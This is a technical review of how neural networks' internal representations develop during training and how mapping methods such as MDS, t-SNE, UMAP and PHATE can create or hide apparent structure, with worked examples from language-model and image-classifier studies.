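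The scores cannot show whether broad distinctions came first, because all 35 categories are at roughly the same level and the classifier compares each one with everything else. Suppose the readout had learned only to separate nouns from other tokens, and nouns made up 20% of the vocabulary. A classifier that labeled every noun an animal would be right about all the animals and 80% of the other tokens, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. Many categories could therefore become decodable at once either from learning a few broad distinctions or from learning each category separately at the same time. Testing the order would require a second set of classifiers for finer contrasts, such as animals against plants, and more checkpoints than the four between steps 128 and 1,000.

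### Why image classifiers are a harder case

The correct outputs in Rogers and McClelland's network contained the hierarchy, but the labels of a standard image classifier don't. Each image has one correct label, and "cat" is as different from "dog" as from "truck". Zhao and Thrampoulidis point out that if all the classes are equally common, every contrast between them has the same singular value. In that case, nothing in the labels makes the network separate animals from vehicles before it separates cats from dogs.

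The images may lead a vision network to separate animals from trucks before it separates cats from dogs. In the linear theory, a network learns a contrast faster if the inputs vary more along it, and photos of animals and trucks may differ more in color and shape than photos of cats and dogs do. But similar images may have similar hidden representations before any learning, as in the network that Jain and colleagues trained on pixels. An early map that groups images by type could therefore reflect only similarities between their pixels.

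A hierarchy that appears during training may later disappear. Classifiers trained for long enough on balanced classes tend toward *neural collapse*, in which images of the same class have nearly identical representations in the last hidden layer and all the classes are equally far apart. At that point, cats are as far from dogs as from trucks, and a map of the last layer alone would show no animal group, even if one had formed earlier in training.

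Zhao and Thrampoulidis tested the order of learning in a small image classifier by making some classes more common than others. They trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, on four handwritten digits. Two of the digits had 100 examples each and the other two had 10. From their formula, the squared singular values are in the ratio 10 : 5.5 : 1 for these contrasts:

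| Contrast | Relative squared singular value |
|---|---|
| One common digit against the other | 10 |
| Common digits against rare digits | 5.5 |
| One rare digit against the other | 1 |

At first the network assigned every image to the same common digit. By step 13, it told the two common digits apart but misclassified the rare ones. By step 55, it confused only the two rare digits with each other, and by step 60 it made no mistakes. The network learned these distinctions in the order of their singular values, rather than from broad to fine. The broadest contrast, between common and rare digits, came second because the common digits have so many more examples.

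The experiment therefore supports the theory's ordering by strength, but it also shows that class frequency can override any hierarchy. Digits have no natural taxonomy, so the experiment provides no evidence about categories such as animals and vehicles. To test those, a researcher would have to record the distances between a hidden layer's representations of cats, dogs and trucks at every epoch, starting before training, and check whether the cat–truck distance rises above its initial value before the cat–dog distance does.

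### Do verb classes come before verbs?

Linguists have long disagreed about how children learn which words go together. Some think children learn early how whole classes of verbs behave, while others think they memorize what they have heard with each verb and generalize later. Researchers had already compared the two views in fully trained language models. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) followed a model through its training, using 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI design, over 400,000 training steps.

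The study compared 35 verbs such as "give" and "sell", which take a recipient after "to", with 36 verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk", which take a place. It used natural sentences with these verbs, cut each one off after "to the", and recorded the probability that GPT-2 gave to every next token. Averaging over sentences gave one set of probabilities per verb.

Jian and Manning measured the distance between two verbs as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their probabilities, which is 0 if the two sets are identical and about 0.69 if they have no tokens in common. The divergences for all pairs form a dissimilarity matrix based on predictions rather than hidden representations. They analyzed this matrix directly, without MDS.

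Jian and Manning tracked the share of verbs that were significantly closer to their own class than to the other class, and the average divergence between verbs of the same class. The share started to rise about 50 steps before the average did, so "give" and "sell" both moved away from "go" before they moved away from each other. In a second comparison, between 16 verbs such as "speak" and "meet" and 16 such as "spray" and "load", both quantities started to rise at the same time. They confirmed these patterns in three training runs.

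To test whether the text alone would produce this order, Jian and Manning also built a learner that only counts. It counts the words that occur near each verb in the training text and calculates its probabilities from those counts. This learner showed the reverse order. Verbs of the same class first diverged, because each had occurred with a few different words, and then became more similar as the counts grew. The classes separated only after that. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2, unlike the counting learner, tends to form abstractions first.

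Another of their experiments fits less well with a simple broad-to-fine order. In "the person that they sold the land to", nothing needs to follow "to", because "the person" already fills that role. GPT-2 learned this pattern one verb class at a time. The median verb in the "speak" and "meet" class started to show the effect at step 950, and the median verb in the "give" and "sell" class at step 1,900. If GPT-2 had learned the pattern as one broad rule, it would have applied it to all verbs at about the same time.

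All these timings come from the model's outputs, and hidden representations may develop at different times. He et al. found a large gap between the two in the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia. By step 512, a simple classifier could identify almost perfectly from the hidden representation whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. The model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance, because its readout had not yet learned to use that information. In small models, a higher learning rate for the readout closed such gaps sooner. A 50-step lead in GPT-2's predictions may therefore be larger, smaller or absent in its hidden layers.

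### How a memorizer can separate classes first

In *Exemplars in Disguise* (August 2026), Houghton and Kapatsinski raised a more fundamental objection. They showed that a learner with no classes can appear to learn classes first.

Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated 71 verbs in two classes and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred words, some shared with every verb, some only with its own class, and the rest mostly its own. The learner kept a separate record for each verb, so nothing it learned about "give" could affect "sell". In the simplest version, each verb's probabilities moved in a straight line from equal probabilities for all words to the correct ones. By their tests, the classes separated before individual verbs in 85% of 5,400 runs and after them in 12%. In the remaining 3%, they could not date both separations.

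This is because the two tests measure different things. The class test is relative, so verbs pass if they are closer to their own class than to the other one by any amount. The verb test has an absolute threshold, which requires the average divergence within classes to exceed 0.01.

A case with four verbs and four possible next words shows the effect. Suppose the correct probabilities for "family", "public", "airport" and "scene" are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 after "give", and 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 after "sell". After "go" they are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, and after "walk" they are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The learner starts with a probability of 0.25 for every word and moves each verb's probabilities in a straight line toward the correct values.

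| Progress toward correct values | Divergence, give–sell | Divergence, give–go | Own class closer? | Within-class divergence above 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000004 | 0.00002 | Yes | No |
| 10% | 0.0004 | 0.002 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 0.008 | 0.048 | Yes | No |
| 60% | 0.011 | 0.070 | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | 0.025 | 0.198 | Yes | Yes |

At 1% progress, "give" is already five times as far from "go" as from "sell". With 35 verbs in each class, a rank-based test would detect this difference immediately. The divergence within classes doesn't reach 0.01 until 58%. By these tests, the classes separate at the very beginning of training and the verbs within each class separate in the second half, even though the learner has made the same progress on every verb and every word.

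A different pair of tests reverses the order for the same learner. If we date each separation by when the divergence reaches half its final value, "give" and "sell" separate at 66% progress and "give" and "go" at 71%, so the individual verbs separate slightly before the classes.

The straight-line learner is unrealistic because it never sees actual words. In the other version, Houghton and Kapatsinski had the learner read words one at a time and count them, like Jian and Manning's counting learner. It starts as if it had already seen every word in the vocabulary k times after each verb. The larger k is, the less a single new word changes its probabilities.

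| k | Classes first | Verbs first | Same time | Not both detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 98.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% | 9.9% | 2.8% |

The first word the learner reads after each verb shows why. Suppose it sees "family" after "give" and "public" after "sell". If k is 0.01, the divergence between the two verbs jumps to 0.06, six times the threshold, just because the first words happened to differ. If k is 1, the divergence is only 0.0002, and the differences between individual verbs stay below the threshold until the learner has seen many words. By then, the class test has already detected the words that the verbs of each class share.

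Jian and Manning's counting learner used a k of 0.5, which is at the turning point in this table. But real verbs differ greatly in frequency, and when Houghton and Kapatsinski added such differences, the turning point rose to between 3 and 5. A counting learner with a k of 0.5 would then separate individual verbs first, as Jian and Manning's did. The comparison is loose because GPT-2's vocabulary is about 50 times larger than the simulated one, but the contrast between GPT-2 and one counting learner is clearly weak evidence that GPT-2 forms abstractions.

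The 85% is an average over 108 combinations of settings that the researchers chose, not an estimate for English. When the verbs of a class shared few words of their own and some preferred words were much more likely than others, the classes separated first in only 3% of runs.

The verb test is also partly a reconstruction, because Jian and Manning describe the start of the rise in within-class divergence for the verb classes without giving a numerical threshold. They use a value of 0.01 for relative clauses, but there it is an increase over the first 30 training steps. The objection to their conclusion probably still holds, because Houghton and Kapatsinski got the same order with other thresholds, and someone who judges from a graph when a curve starts to rise is also waiting for it to reach a visible size.

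### What an early fork says about abstraction

The straight-line learner is a case of uniform growth, like Saxe and colleagues' network without a hidden layer. In the example with four verbs, the Euclidean distance from "give" to "go" is always 2.2 times the distance from "give" to "sell", so an MDS map of this learner would have no fork. A fork is therefore evidence against uniform growth, which the order of the two onset tests does not provide.

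In practice, the fork can be hard to recognize because real networks don't start from a single point. Houghton and Kapatsinski checked the first checkpoint of a small transformer and found an average divergence of 0.0074 both within and between the two verb classes, so these early differences were unrelated to class. If real differences then grow uniformly on top of them, the ratio of between-class to within-class distance starts at 1 and climbs to its final value, and the early part of that climb looks the same as progressive differentiation.

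Progressive differentiation makes the ratio of average distances rise above its final value and then fall back. Uniform growth never does this, and random early differences only pull the ratio toward 1. A useful test is therefore to plot the ratio at every checkpoint and see whether it peaks before the end of training.

Jian and Manning's results hint at a peak, since the separation between the "give" and "go" classes was greatest at step 3,000, while verbs of the same class kept diverging until step 400,000. But their graph of class separation shows the share of verbs that pass the relative test. That share can't exceed 100%, so it would also level off under uniform growth. The ratio of average distances at the same checkpoints would be much more informative.

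A peak in the ratio would still only describe the order in which distances grow. To call the early groups abstract, we would need evidence that learning about one member changes what the network predicts for the others. A pure memorizer can't do this, but the hidden layer of the four-item network does it from the start. The mixed ranking in the artificial language of Wang and colleagues is better evidence of such sharing than any of the onset dates. A learner with a separate record for each P token would have no basis for ranking an incorrect Q token above an N token, since neither ever follows that P token.

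A more elaborate memorizer might still favor Q tokens in general without having a category Q. Every M token occurs before Q tokens from all four quarters, so the memorizer could do this by also recording what comes three places after each M token and mixing that record with the one for the P token.

The same problem affects a later experiment that might seem to answer Houghton and Kapatsinski, though it doesn't cite them. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained transformers on half of the 100,000 possible sentences of another artificial language and tested them on sentences from the other half. Early in training, the networks' predictions improved equally for seen and unseen sentences. The researchers take this as evidence that the networks learned categories from the beginning. But every pair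 of neighboring tokens in the unseen sentences had occurred in about 500 training sentences, so a learner that only recorded which tokens follow which would also do equally well on both.

Houghton and Kapatsinski doubt that the distinction between classes and items makes sense for such networks. Learning what follows "give" already involves learning most of what "give" shares with "sell", so there may be no separate class knowledge to learn before or after knowledge of the items. They also cite Kapatsinski's finding that transformers combine what they have seen of a particular word with averages over similar words, and suggest that this makes GPT-2 behave like a counting learner with a large k. I think this counts against the comparison as much as for it, because a network that averages over similar words passes information between them, which Houghton and Kapatsinski's memorizers never do.

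Tokens can also stay grouped on a map after the network loses the generalization that the group seems to represent. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues calculated the center of a category's embeddings and inserted it into a sentence as if it were a token. By step 300, the largest network responded to the center of category M as it would to a real M token, by predicting the category that follows M. After much longer training, the real M tokens still mostly produced the right prediction, but their center no longer did. The network had become specialized to the exact positions of the tokens it was trained on. A map showing only those tokens could look the same at both times.

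## What do PHATE, t-SNE and UMAP add?

MDS tries to reproduce every distance in the dissimilarity matrix. This often fails for large collections, partly because distances in spaces with many dimensions tend to be nearly equal, which leaves few differences for a flat map to show. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each converted by a language model into a list of 768 numbers. The MDS map was a blur, while t-SNE and UMAP maps of the same lists showed separate clusters for recognizable topics such as video games and mathematics.

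t-SNE and UMAP produce these separate clusters by preserving near neighbors and discarding most other distances. This works well for sorting a collection into groups. But progressive differentiation is a claim about how the distances between groups grow, which both methods discard. PHATE keeps more of the overall layout, and one version of it was built for training histories.

### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

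t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) works in three steps:

1. For each point, it gives every other point a weight that falls with distance, and scales these weights to add up to 1. It sets how fast the weights fall separately for each point, so that every point has the same effective number of neighbors. This number is the *perplexity*.
2. It puts the points on the page in some starting arrangement and calculates a second set of weights from their distances there.
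3. It moves the points until the two sets of weights match as closely as possible. In effect, neighbors attract each other and all points repel each other until the forces balance.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) starts from a list of each point's nearest neighbors and, like t-SNE, balances attraction and repulsion between points. Its attraction is stronger than t-SNE's, so its clusters are tighter.

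The weights in step 1 limit what the map can show. The table gives the canary's weights for the robin, the salmon and the oak at a perplexity of 2, using the distances invented earlier for progressive differentiation and uniform growth:

| Case | Distances to robin, salmon, oak | Robin | Salmon | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive differentiation, second checkpoint | 0.1, 0.2, 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
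| The same, with the oak 10 times as far away | 0.1, 0.2, 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Uniform growth, second checkpoint | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Uniform growth, last checkpoint | 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Moving the oak from 2 to 20 hardly changes the weights. Once the plants are outside the canary's neighborhood, t-SNE's weights barely depend on how far away they are. Multiplying every distance by the same factor doesn't change the weights at all, so separate maps of the checkpoints could be identical even though every distance had more than doubled.

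In a joint embedding, t-SNE and UMAP can also spread the tight bundle of items from the start of training over as much of the plot as the groups at the end, because they adjust the size of each point's neighborhood to the local density.

The choice of method affects the order in which splits appear. On an MDS map, a fork becomes visible when the distance between two groups is large relative to the size of the map. On a t-SNE or UMAP map, two groups can separate as soon as their members have few neighbors in the other group, however small the gap is. This criterion is relative, like the test for verb classes in GPT-2, and under uniform growth the groups can satisfy it very early.

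Group size also affects which groups UMAP separates. If UMAP links each item to 15 neighbors, 40 animals can form a separate cluster from 40 plants, but 10 birds are too few to fill their neighbor lists, so they stay linked to some other animals. Separate maps of each checkpoint could therefore show broad groups before narrow ones simply because the broad groups are bigger.

De Bodt and colleagues give an example of a hierarchy that neighbor methods hide. They mapped 23,800 mouse brain cells from three classes (inhibitory neurons, excitatory neurons and non-neural cells) that divide into smaller families. PCA and MDS clearly showed the three classes. t-SNE and UMAP showed about a dozen well-separated families but not which of them belonged to the same class.

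These methods can also exaggerate how separate groups are. In maps of human genetic data, a person whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. Likewise, an item moving gradually from one group to another during training could appear to be in the second group already.

### How PHATE measures distance

PHATE measures how easily a random walk can get from one point to another:

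1. It turns the distances between points into weights that are high for near neighbors, adjusting for local crowding as t-SNE does.
2. It scales each point's weights to add up to 1, which makes them the probabilities of a random walk's next step.
3. It lets the walk run for several steps, a number that it chooses automatically. Each point now has a list of probabilities for where a walk from it ends.
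4. It takes the logarithm of every probability, calculates the Euclidean distance between each pair of lists and draws the result with metric MDS.

The walk moves mainly between neighbors, so PHATE measures long distances along chains of points. Taking the logarithm makes a difference between probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 count as much as one between 0.1 and 0.01, so distant points still affect the comparison.

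PHATE is good at showing gradual change. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue of different ages. PHATE showed a continuous path of development, while UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasized separate clusters. PHATE's map of the Wikipedia paragraphs was hard to interpret, probably because those data have no prominent continuous structure. PHATE seems a natural choice for training histories because a network usually changes only a little between nearby checkpoints, but for the same reason, a continuous path on its map is to be expected.

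### Multislice PHATE

Gigante, Krishnaswamy, Charles and Mishne adapted PHATE to visualize networks during training in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*. Each point on their map is a hidden unit at one epoch. Their first example is a network with three layers of 64 units, which they trained for 300 epochs to recognize the handwritten digits in MNIST. The map has 57,600 points, one for each of the 192 units at each epoch.

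"Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks" describes a unit by its activations on a fixed sample of images. At each epoch, it standardizes these activations by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Without this step, most of the variation would come from the units' biases. The overall size of a unit's activations also means little by itself, because the weights in the next layer can compensate for it. But standardizing removes overall growth from the map, so a unit doesn't move if its response to every image doubles.

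Multislice PHATE then allows two kinds of link:

- Two units in the same epoch have the weight exp(−(d/σ)^α), where d is the distance between their standardized lists. σ is the distance from a unit to its kth nearest neighbor in that epoch, and α controls how sharply the weight falls.
- A unit has the weight exp(−d²/ε²) with itself at another epoch. ε is the average distance from a unit to one of its nearest neighbors among its own lists at other epochs.

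All other pairs have a weight of zero. A random walk can therefore go from unit 5 at epoch 10 to another unit at epoch 10, or to unit 5 at another epoch, but not directly to unit 9 at epoch 11. The method then averages the weights in the two directions and applies PHATE's random walk and metric MDS.

On the resulting map, the units move a lot in the early epochs and less later. Units that respond most strongly to the same digit gradually gather, even if they are in different layers.

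### How faithful is the map?

Gigante and colleagues compared Multislice PHATE with other methods, each with and without the special links. They counted how many of a unit's 10 nearest neighbors within an epoch were still among its 10 nearest on the map. They did the same for each unit's nearest epochs. They also correlated how fast the units moved on the map with how fast the validation loss (the error on images not used for training) changed.

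| | Multislice PHATE | Standard PHATE | Multislice t-SNE | Standard t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors kept within an epoch | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Neighbors kept across epochs | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Correlation with change in loss | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.04 |

Standard PHATE's score of 0.05 is about chance level, since picking 10 of the 191 other units at random would find 5% of the true neighbors on average. Multislice PHATE is clearly better, but about three-quarters of a unit's nearest neighbors on its map are still wrong. Multislice PHATE scores much higher across epochs, although standard t-SNE does slightly better there. Its map is therefore good for following a unit's own history but only a rough guide to which units resemble each other at a given moment.

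The correlation of 0.81 shows that the units slow down on the map when learning slows down. Standard t-SNE doesn't show this slowdown, probably because it evens out crowded and empty regions. But a map could show the slowdown at the right time and still put the units in the wrong groups.

The smooth paths are partly built into the method. Suppose a unit's activations at different epochs were unrelated random lists. In many dimensions, these lists would all be about equally far apart, and ε would be close to that distance. The links between them would have a weight of about exp(−1), or 0.37, but links between different units at different epochs would be zero. The method would therefore keep the unit's points together even though nothing about its behavior had persisted, so a separate connected path for each unit is not evidence about training. An ordered path does contain information about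 training, because the method would not put random lists in the right order.

Gigante and colleagues also used the maps to study forgetting. They trained networks on five tasks in turn, each with two digits, and measured how much the groups of units on the map changed when the task switched. Across nine combinations of task setting and training method, they report a correlation of −0.94 between the stability of the groups and the final loss. The correlation comes mostly from the three combinations in the hardest setting, which had the least stable groups and the highest losses. Among the other six, the correlation, calculated from the published averages, is only about −0.1.

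Another experiment compared eight networks trained with different methods, and some of the networks mainly memorized their training images. Networks whose units spread out more on the map had a smaller gap between training and validation loss, with a rank correlation of −0.98. The map may therefore help detect memorization without a separate set of test images, although eight networks are a small sample.

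In these maps, a fork means that two hidden units have started to respond differently to the images. None of the maps shows when a network separates a canary from a salmon. A researcher could use items as the points instead, linking the canary to itself across checkpoints. But the links within a checkpoint adjust to local distances, so they still wouldn't change if all the distances grew by the same factor.

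### Adding time-steps for recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden activations back into itself, so a unit has a different activation at each time-step as well as at each epoch. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to cover both. Each point is a unit at one time-step in one epoch. Links connect different units only at the same time-step of the same epoch, while a unit has links to itself at every other time-step and epoch.

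The number of points grows quickly. A network with 30 units and 50 time-steps produces 150,000 points over 100 epochs. The method also uses a single bandwidth for all of a unit's links to itself, so it treats a change within a sequence the same as a change during training. A reader needs to color the points by time-step and by epoch to tell the two apart.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with known changes, and it recovered the general course of those changes. They then applied it to networks trained on recordings of brain activity and human movement. In the maps, the networks appeared to go through phases of training in which they processed information and later compressed it. These phases agreed with other measures, including how well simple classifiers could read information from the hidden states and how much removing individual time-steps reduced performance.

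### Maps of susceptibilities

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses UMAP to follow a small transformer, with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, through training. Each point is a token in its context, as in a map of items, but its position is computed from 16 *susceptibilities*, one per head, instead of a hidden representation.

A susceptibility measures how a head is involved in predicting a token. To estimate it, the researchers randomly nudge the head's weights, favoring nudges that do little damage overall, and keep the other weights fixed. For each nudge, they record the rise in the network's average loss, and the loss on this token minus the average loss. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two numbers.

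For example, suppose two nudges raise the average loss by 0.1 and 0.3, and the differences for the token are 0 and 0.4. The mean of the products is 0.06 and the product of the means is 0.04, so the covariance is 0.02 and the susceptibility is −0.02. A negative value means damaging the head tends to worsen this prediction more than others, so the head normally supports it, while a positive value means the head tends to work against it.

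Wang, Baker and colleagues calculated these lists for 260,000 tokens and published maps for four checkpoints:

| Training step | What the map shows |
|---|---|
| 900 | A thin, elongated shape in which different kinds of token are mixed |
| 9,000 | A cluster of spacing tokens has left the main body, which is still mixed |
| 17,500 | Induction patterns occupy one side of a thicker body, and the spacing cluster is attached at one end |
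| 49,900 | Clear bands of different token types, with the spacing tokens forming a "fin" |

An induction pattern is an uncommon pair of tokens that has already occurred in the same text, so the network can predict the second token by looking back. Earlier studies of this network had found which heads do this and when they developed. The separation of induction patterns on the map fits those results. The separation also appears in the data without UMAP. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second principal component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

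The spacing fin, which was new, consists of spaces and similar tokens that follow other spacing tokens. Tokens closer to the edge of the fin have more spacing tokens before them. The researchers suggest that the network has learned to count these preceding tokens, but they don't yet know how it would do so.

### How much of this comes from UMAP?

A single principal component accounts for 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training. It roughly reflects a token's average susceptibility, or whether the heads as a whole support or oppose the prediction. Almost everything else on the maps comes from the small remaining share of the variance. In a PCA plot with equal scales, the final cloud of points would be about six times as long as it is wide.

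UMAP can be useful because it makes small differences easier to see. The spacing fin isn't visible in the first three principal components, and the remaining components account for only 1.6% of the variance. But the average susceptibilities of spacing tokens, compared across all 16 values, also change with the number of preceding spaces.

Wang, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP doesn't preserve global structure and makes data look more evenly dense than they are. They chose it because it is fast and accurate about near neighbors, and they limited their claims to large patterns that depend on which points are close together. They also varied the number of neighbors from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that didn't appear every time. This is a reasonable defense of the groups they describe, but it doesn't make the distances between the groups meaningful.

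Networks trained from four different random starts ended with similar maps, including a spacing fin, but the spacing tokens detached early in only two of them. This weakens the developmental story, because similar final maps can have different histories and the fin can form without early detachment.

Each checkpoint also seems to have its own map. The paper doesn't say so directly, but it describes a data table with 260,000 rows for one fixed set of weights, which matches the number of tokens at a single checkpoint. It mentions no alignment of the maps beyond arrows that mark the direction of the long axis. If the maps are separate and unaligned, a reader can compare which groups are neighbors on two maps but can't measure how far a token moved between them.

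Four maps also show only roughly when changes happened. The average susceptibility to induction patterns began to change around step 2,000 and changed rapidly sometime before step 10,000, but the map at step 9,000 doesn't yet show the separation. Adding maps would take a lot of computation, since calculating the susceptibilities for one checkpoint takes about three times as much as training this network, according to *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026).

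Even with more maps, the study would not directly test progressive differentiation. In the main network, spacing tokens separated earlier than induction patterns did, but neither is a subgroup of the other.

### Changing the data to test the map

Wang and Murfet tested the fin by changing the training text. They replaced runs of spaces with single spaces, trained a new network and mapped its susceptibilities on the original text. The fin disappeared, and its tokens were spread out near one end of the map. Because the mapped text was unchanged, the difference must come from what the network had learned.

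They also trained a network on text in which half of the closing curly brackets were replaced with runs of up to 50 brackets. Its map had a new fin, ordered by the number of preceding brackets. This result is a little weaker because they made the map from the altered text and published no map of the original network on that text. Some of the fin could come from the altered text having many more runs of brackets to plot.

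When the researchers removed the influence on training of tokens relevant to induction patterns, the second principal component held only 0.98% of the variance, compared with 2.96% in a normally trained network. Multiplying the tokens' influence by two or four made the induction heads develop earlier, but the component's final share was no higher than with normal training (2.88% and 2.16%, respectively). A small share can therefore indicate that the structure is missing, but the share isn't a good measure of how strongly the researchers encouraged that structure.

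In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) searched for clusters in the full lists of susceptibilities from a trained 14-million-parameter Pythia model and used UMAP only as an illustration. Before the search, they subtracted each token's mean susceptibility, which removes the component that dominated the earlier maps.

Their measure, *conductance*, is roughly the share of a group's links to near neighbors that lead outside the group. It is near 1 for a random group and lower for a well-separated one. They found 510 clusters. For example, one contained asterisks used for multiplication and another contained asterisks used for formatting. The clusters also had conductances well below 1 in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

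Gordon and colleagues did not study training, but a researcher could calculate the conductance of the same groups at every checkpoint to see when each one separates, without making a map. Conductance would still show when neighbors change, so testing for progressive differentiation would also require the actual distances.

### Linking maps over time

t-SNE and UMAP also have versions for data that change over time. Dynamic t-SNE and AlignedUMAP make a map for each time point but add a penalty when an item moves between neighboring maps. This keeps the maps in similar positions, as Procrustes alignment does, but it can also change their shape.

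For example, suppose an item's correct position on one axis is 0 at the first two checkpoints and 1 at the next two. If the method weights squared movement between checkpoints as heavily as squared error in position, the positions that minimize the total are 0.14, 0.29, 0.71 and 0.86. The sudden jump becomes a gradual change that starts too early. A researcher who uses such a map to date a split should therefore check whether the date changes when the movement penalty is weaker.

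### The methods compared

| Method | What a point is | What the map preserves | How time enters | What not to read from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS (joint embedding) | An item at one checkpoint | All distances, as far as two dimensions allow | All checkpoints share one distance table | That overlapping items are identical |
| t-SNE and UMAP | Usually an item | Near neighbors | No built-in role for time | Distances between groups, their relative spread or the size of a split |
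| Dynamic t-SNE and AlignedUMAP | An item at one checkpoint | Near neighbors at each checkpoint | A penalty on movement between maps | That a smooth path means gradual change |
| PHATE | Usually an item | Distances along chains of neighbors | No built-in role for time | Straight-line distances in the original space |
| Multislice PHATE | A hidden unit at one epoch | Mainly each unit's own history, and some of its neighbors | Links from each unit to itself across epochs | Splits between items, overall growth or the mere existence of a connected path |
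| Multiway Multislice PHATE | A hidden unit at one time-step and epoch | Each unit's history and its neighbors at each step | Links from each unit to itself across time-steps and epochs | That every movement is a result of training |
| UMAP of susceptibilities | A token in its context | Tokens with similar susceptibilities | Apparently a separate map for each checkpoint | Distances between hidden representations, or a token's movement between maps |

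## Which patterns can the picture create by itself, and how can they be ruled out?

Even a correctly computed map can show curves, smooth paths and tight groups that come from the method rather than the network. Researchers have worked out exactly what several of these patterns look like, which makes them easier to recognize.

### Straight paths that bend

Suppose the canary's hidden representation moves in a straight line during training, covering a distance of 1 between consecutive checkpoints. Classical MDS recovers the straight line from Euclidean distances. But many distance measures *saturate*, meaning they level off as points get further apart. For example, Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 0.69, and cosine distance never exceeds 1 if no activation is negative.

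Suppose three checkpoints lie on a straight line, each a true distance of 1 from the next, and the measure is 1 − exp(−d), where d is the true distance. Neighboring checkpoints are then 0.63 apart under this measure, but the first and third are only 0.86 apart. They would have to be 1.26 apart to stay on a straight line, so MDS puts an 86-degree corner at the second checkpoint. A reader would think that the network had abruptly changed direction.

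Diaconis and colleagues found this effect in the votes of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They compared 401 members on 669 votes. The map used the distance 1 − exp(−d), where d was roughly the share of votes on which two members disagreed, because they trusted small differences more than large ones. The map showed two horseshoe-shaped curves, one for each party.

To explain the curves, they analyzed points spaced evenly along a line. With a saturating measure, the first axis of the map rises along the line and the second peaks in the middle, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. The curve keeps the points in their real order, which in the voting data broadly agreed with two published ratings of how liberal each member was. The bend is an artifact, and de Bodt and colleagues give horseshoes as an example of shapes without scientific meaning.

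A flat map of two groups can also mislead by showing the spread within only one of them. If the groups are as far apart as the measure allows, the second axis spreads out the members of one group and the third axis, which a flat map omits, spreads out the other. In the voting data, these two axes had similar eigenvalues (0.0076 and 0.0063), much like the tied contrasts in the four-item example. A flat map of training could therefore show the animals moving a long way while the plants barely move, even if both moved equally far.

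The simplest check is to redraw the map from Euclidean distances and see whether the bend remains. If a path seems to double back, a researcher can also compare the original distances from the first checkpoint to each later one. These distances fall if the representation really returned toward its starting point, but keep rising or level off if the path is a horseshoe. Both checks are especially important when the measure saturates by design. Lin, for example, uses a transformation that sets all distances above an upper limit to the same value. This makes comparisons between brains less sensitive to noise, but it would bend long paths on a joint map.

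### Smooth curves from random steps

Euclidean distances can also produce curves. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA shows for a *random walk*, in which every step goes in a new random direction. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two points on the walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. After 100 steps of length 1, the walk is about 10 from its starting point.

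In a high-dimensional random walk of n steps, the position on the kth axis after t steps is proportional to cos(πkt/n)/k, and that axis holds a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first axis holds 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. On the first axis, the walk moves smoothly from one side to the other. On the second, it goes down until halfway through and then comes back up. Plotted against each other, these two axes give a parabola, which belongs to a family of smooth arcs and loops called Lissajous curves.

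The result is closely related to the horseshoe. Diaconis and colleagues' proof uses 1 − exp(−d) in place of the squared distance, and they note that d itself gives similar curves. For a random walk, the squared distance does grow in proportion to the number of steps.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these curves with the training of two image classifiers. One was a linear model, and the other was ResNet-50-v2, a standard network with about 25 million weights, trained for 150,000 steps. In the middle of training, ResNet's paths looked much like a random walk, except that the first axis held even more of the variance. A random walk with a constant drift would do the same, because the first axis follows the drift and the other axes look as they would without it. During training, the linear model's variance became more evenly spread across the axes after the first, as in a random walk that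 is pulled back toward one point.

ResNet's training was not aimless, since the network ended up classifying 71% of the validation images correctly. But its path on the MDS map resembles a random walk's, so a smooth arc can't show whether a network has learned. A high share of variance on the first two axes can't show this either, because a pure random walk puts 76% of its variance there.

Each point on these maps is a complete set of weights, not a hidden representation, but the proof covers any long sequence of independent random steps that can go in many more directions than there are steps. In a linear network with one input unit per item, the canary's hidden representation is the list of weights from the canary's input unit, so the proof applies to it too if the hidden layer is large enough. The proof doesn't cover Rogers and McClelland's map, which plots ten points per item from a network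 with only eight hidden units. In deeper networks, small changes in the weights change the activations roughly in proportion, so over short periods a random walk of the weights should produce an approximate random walk of the representations.

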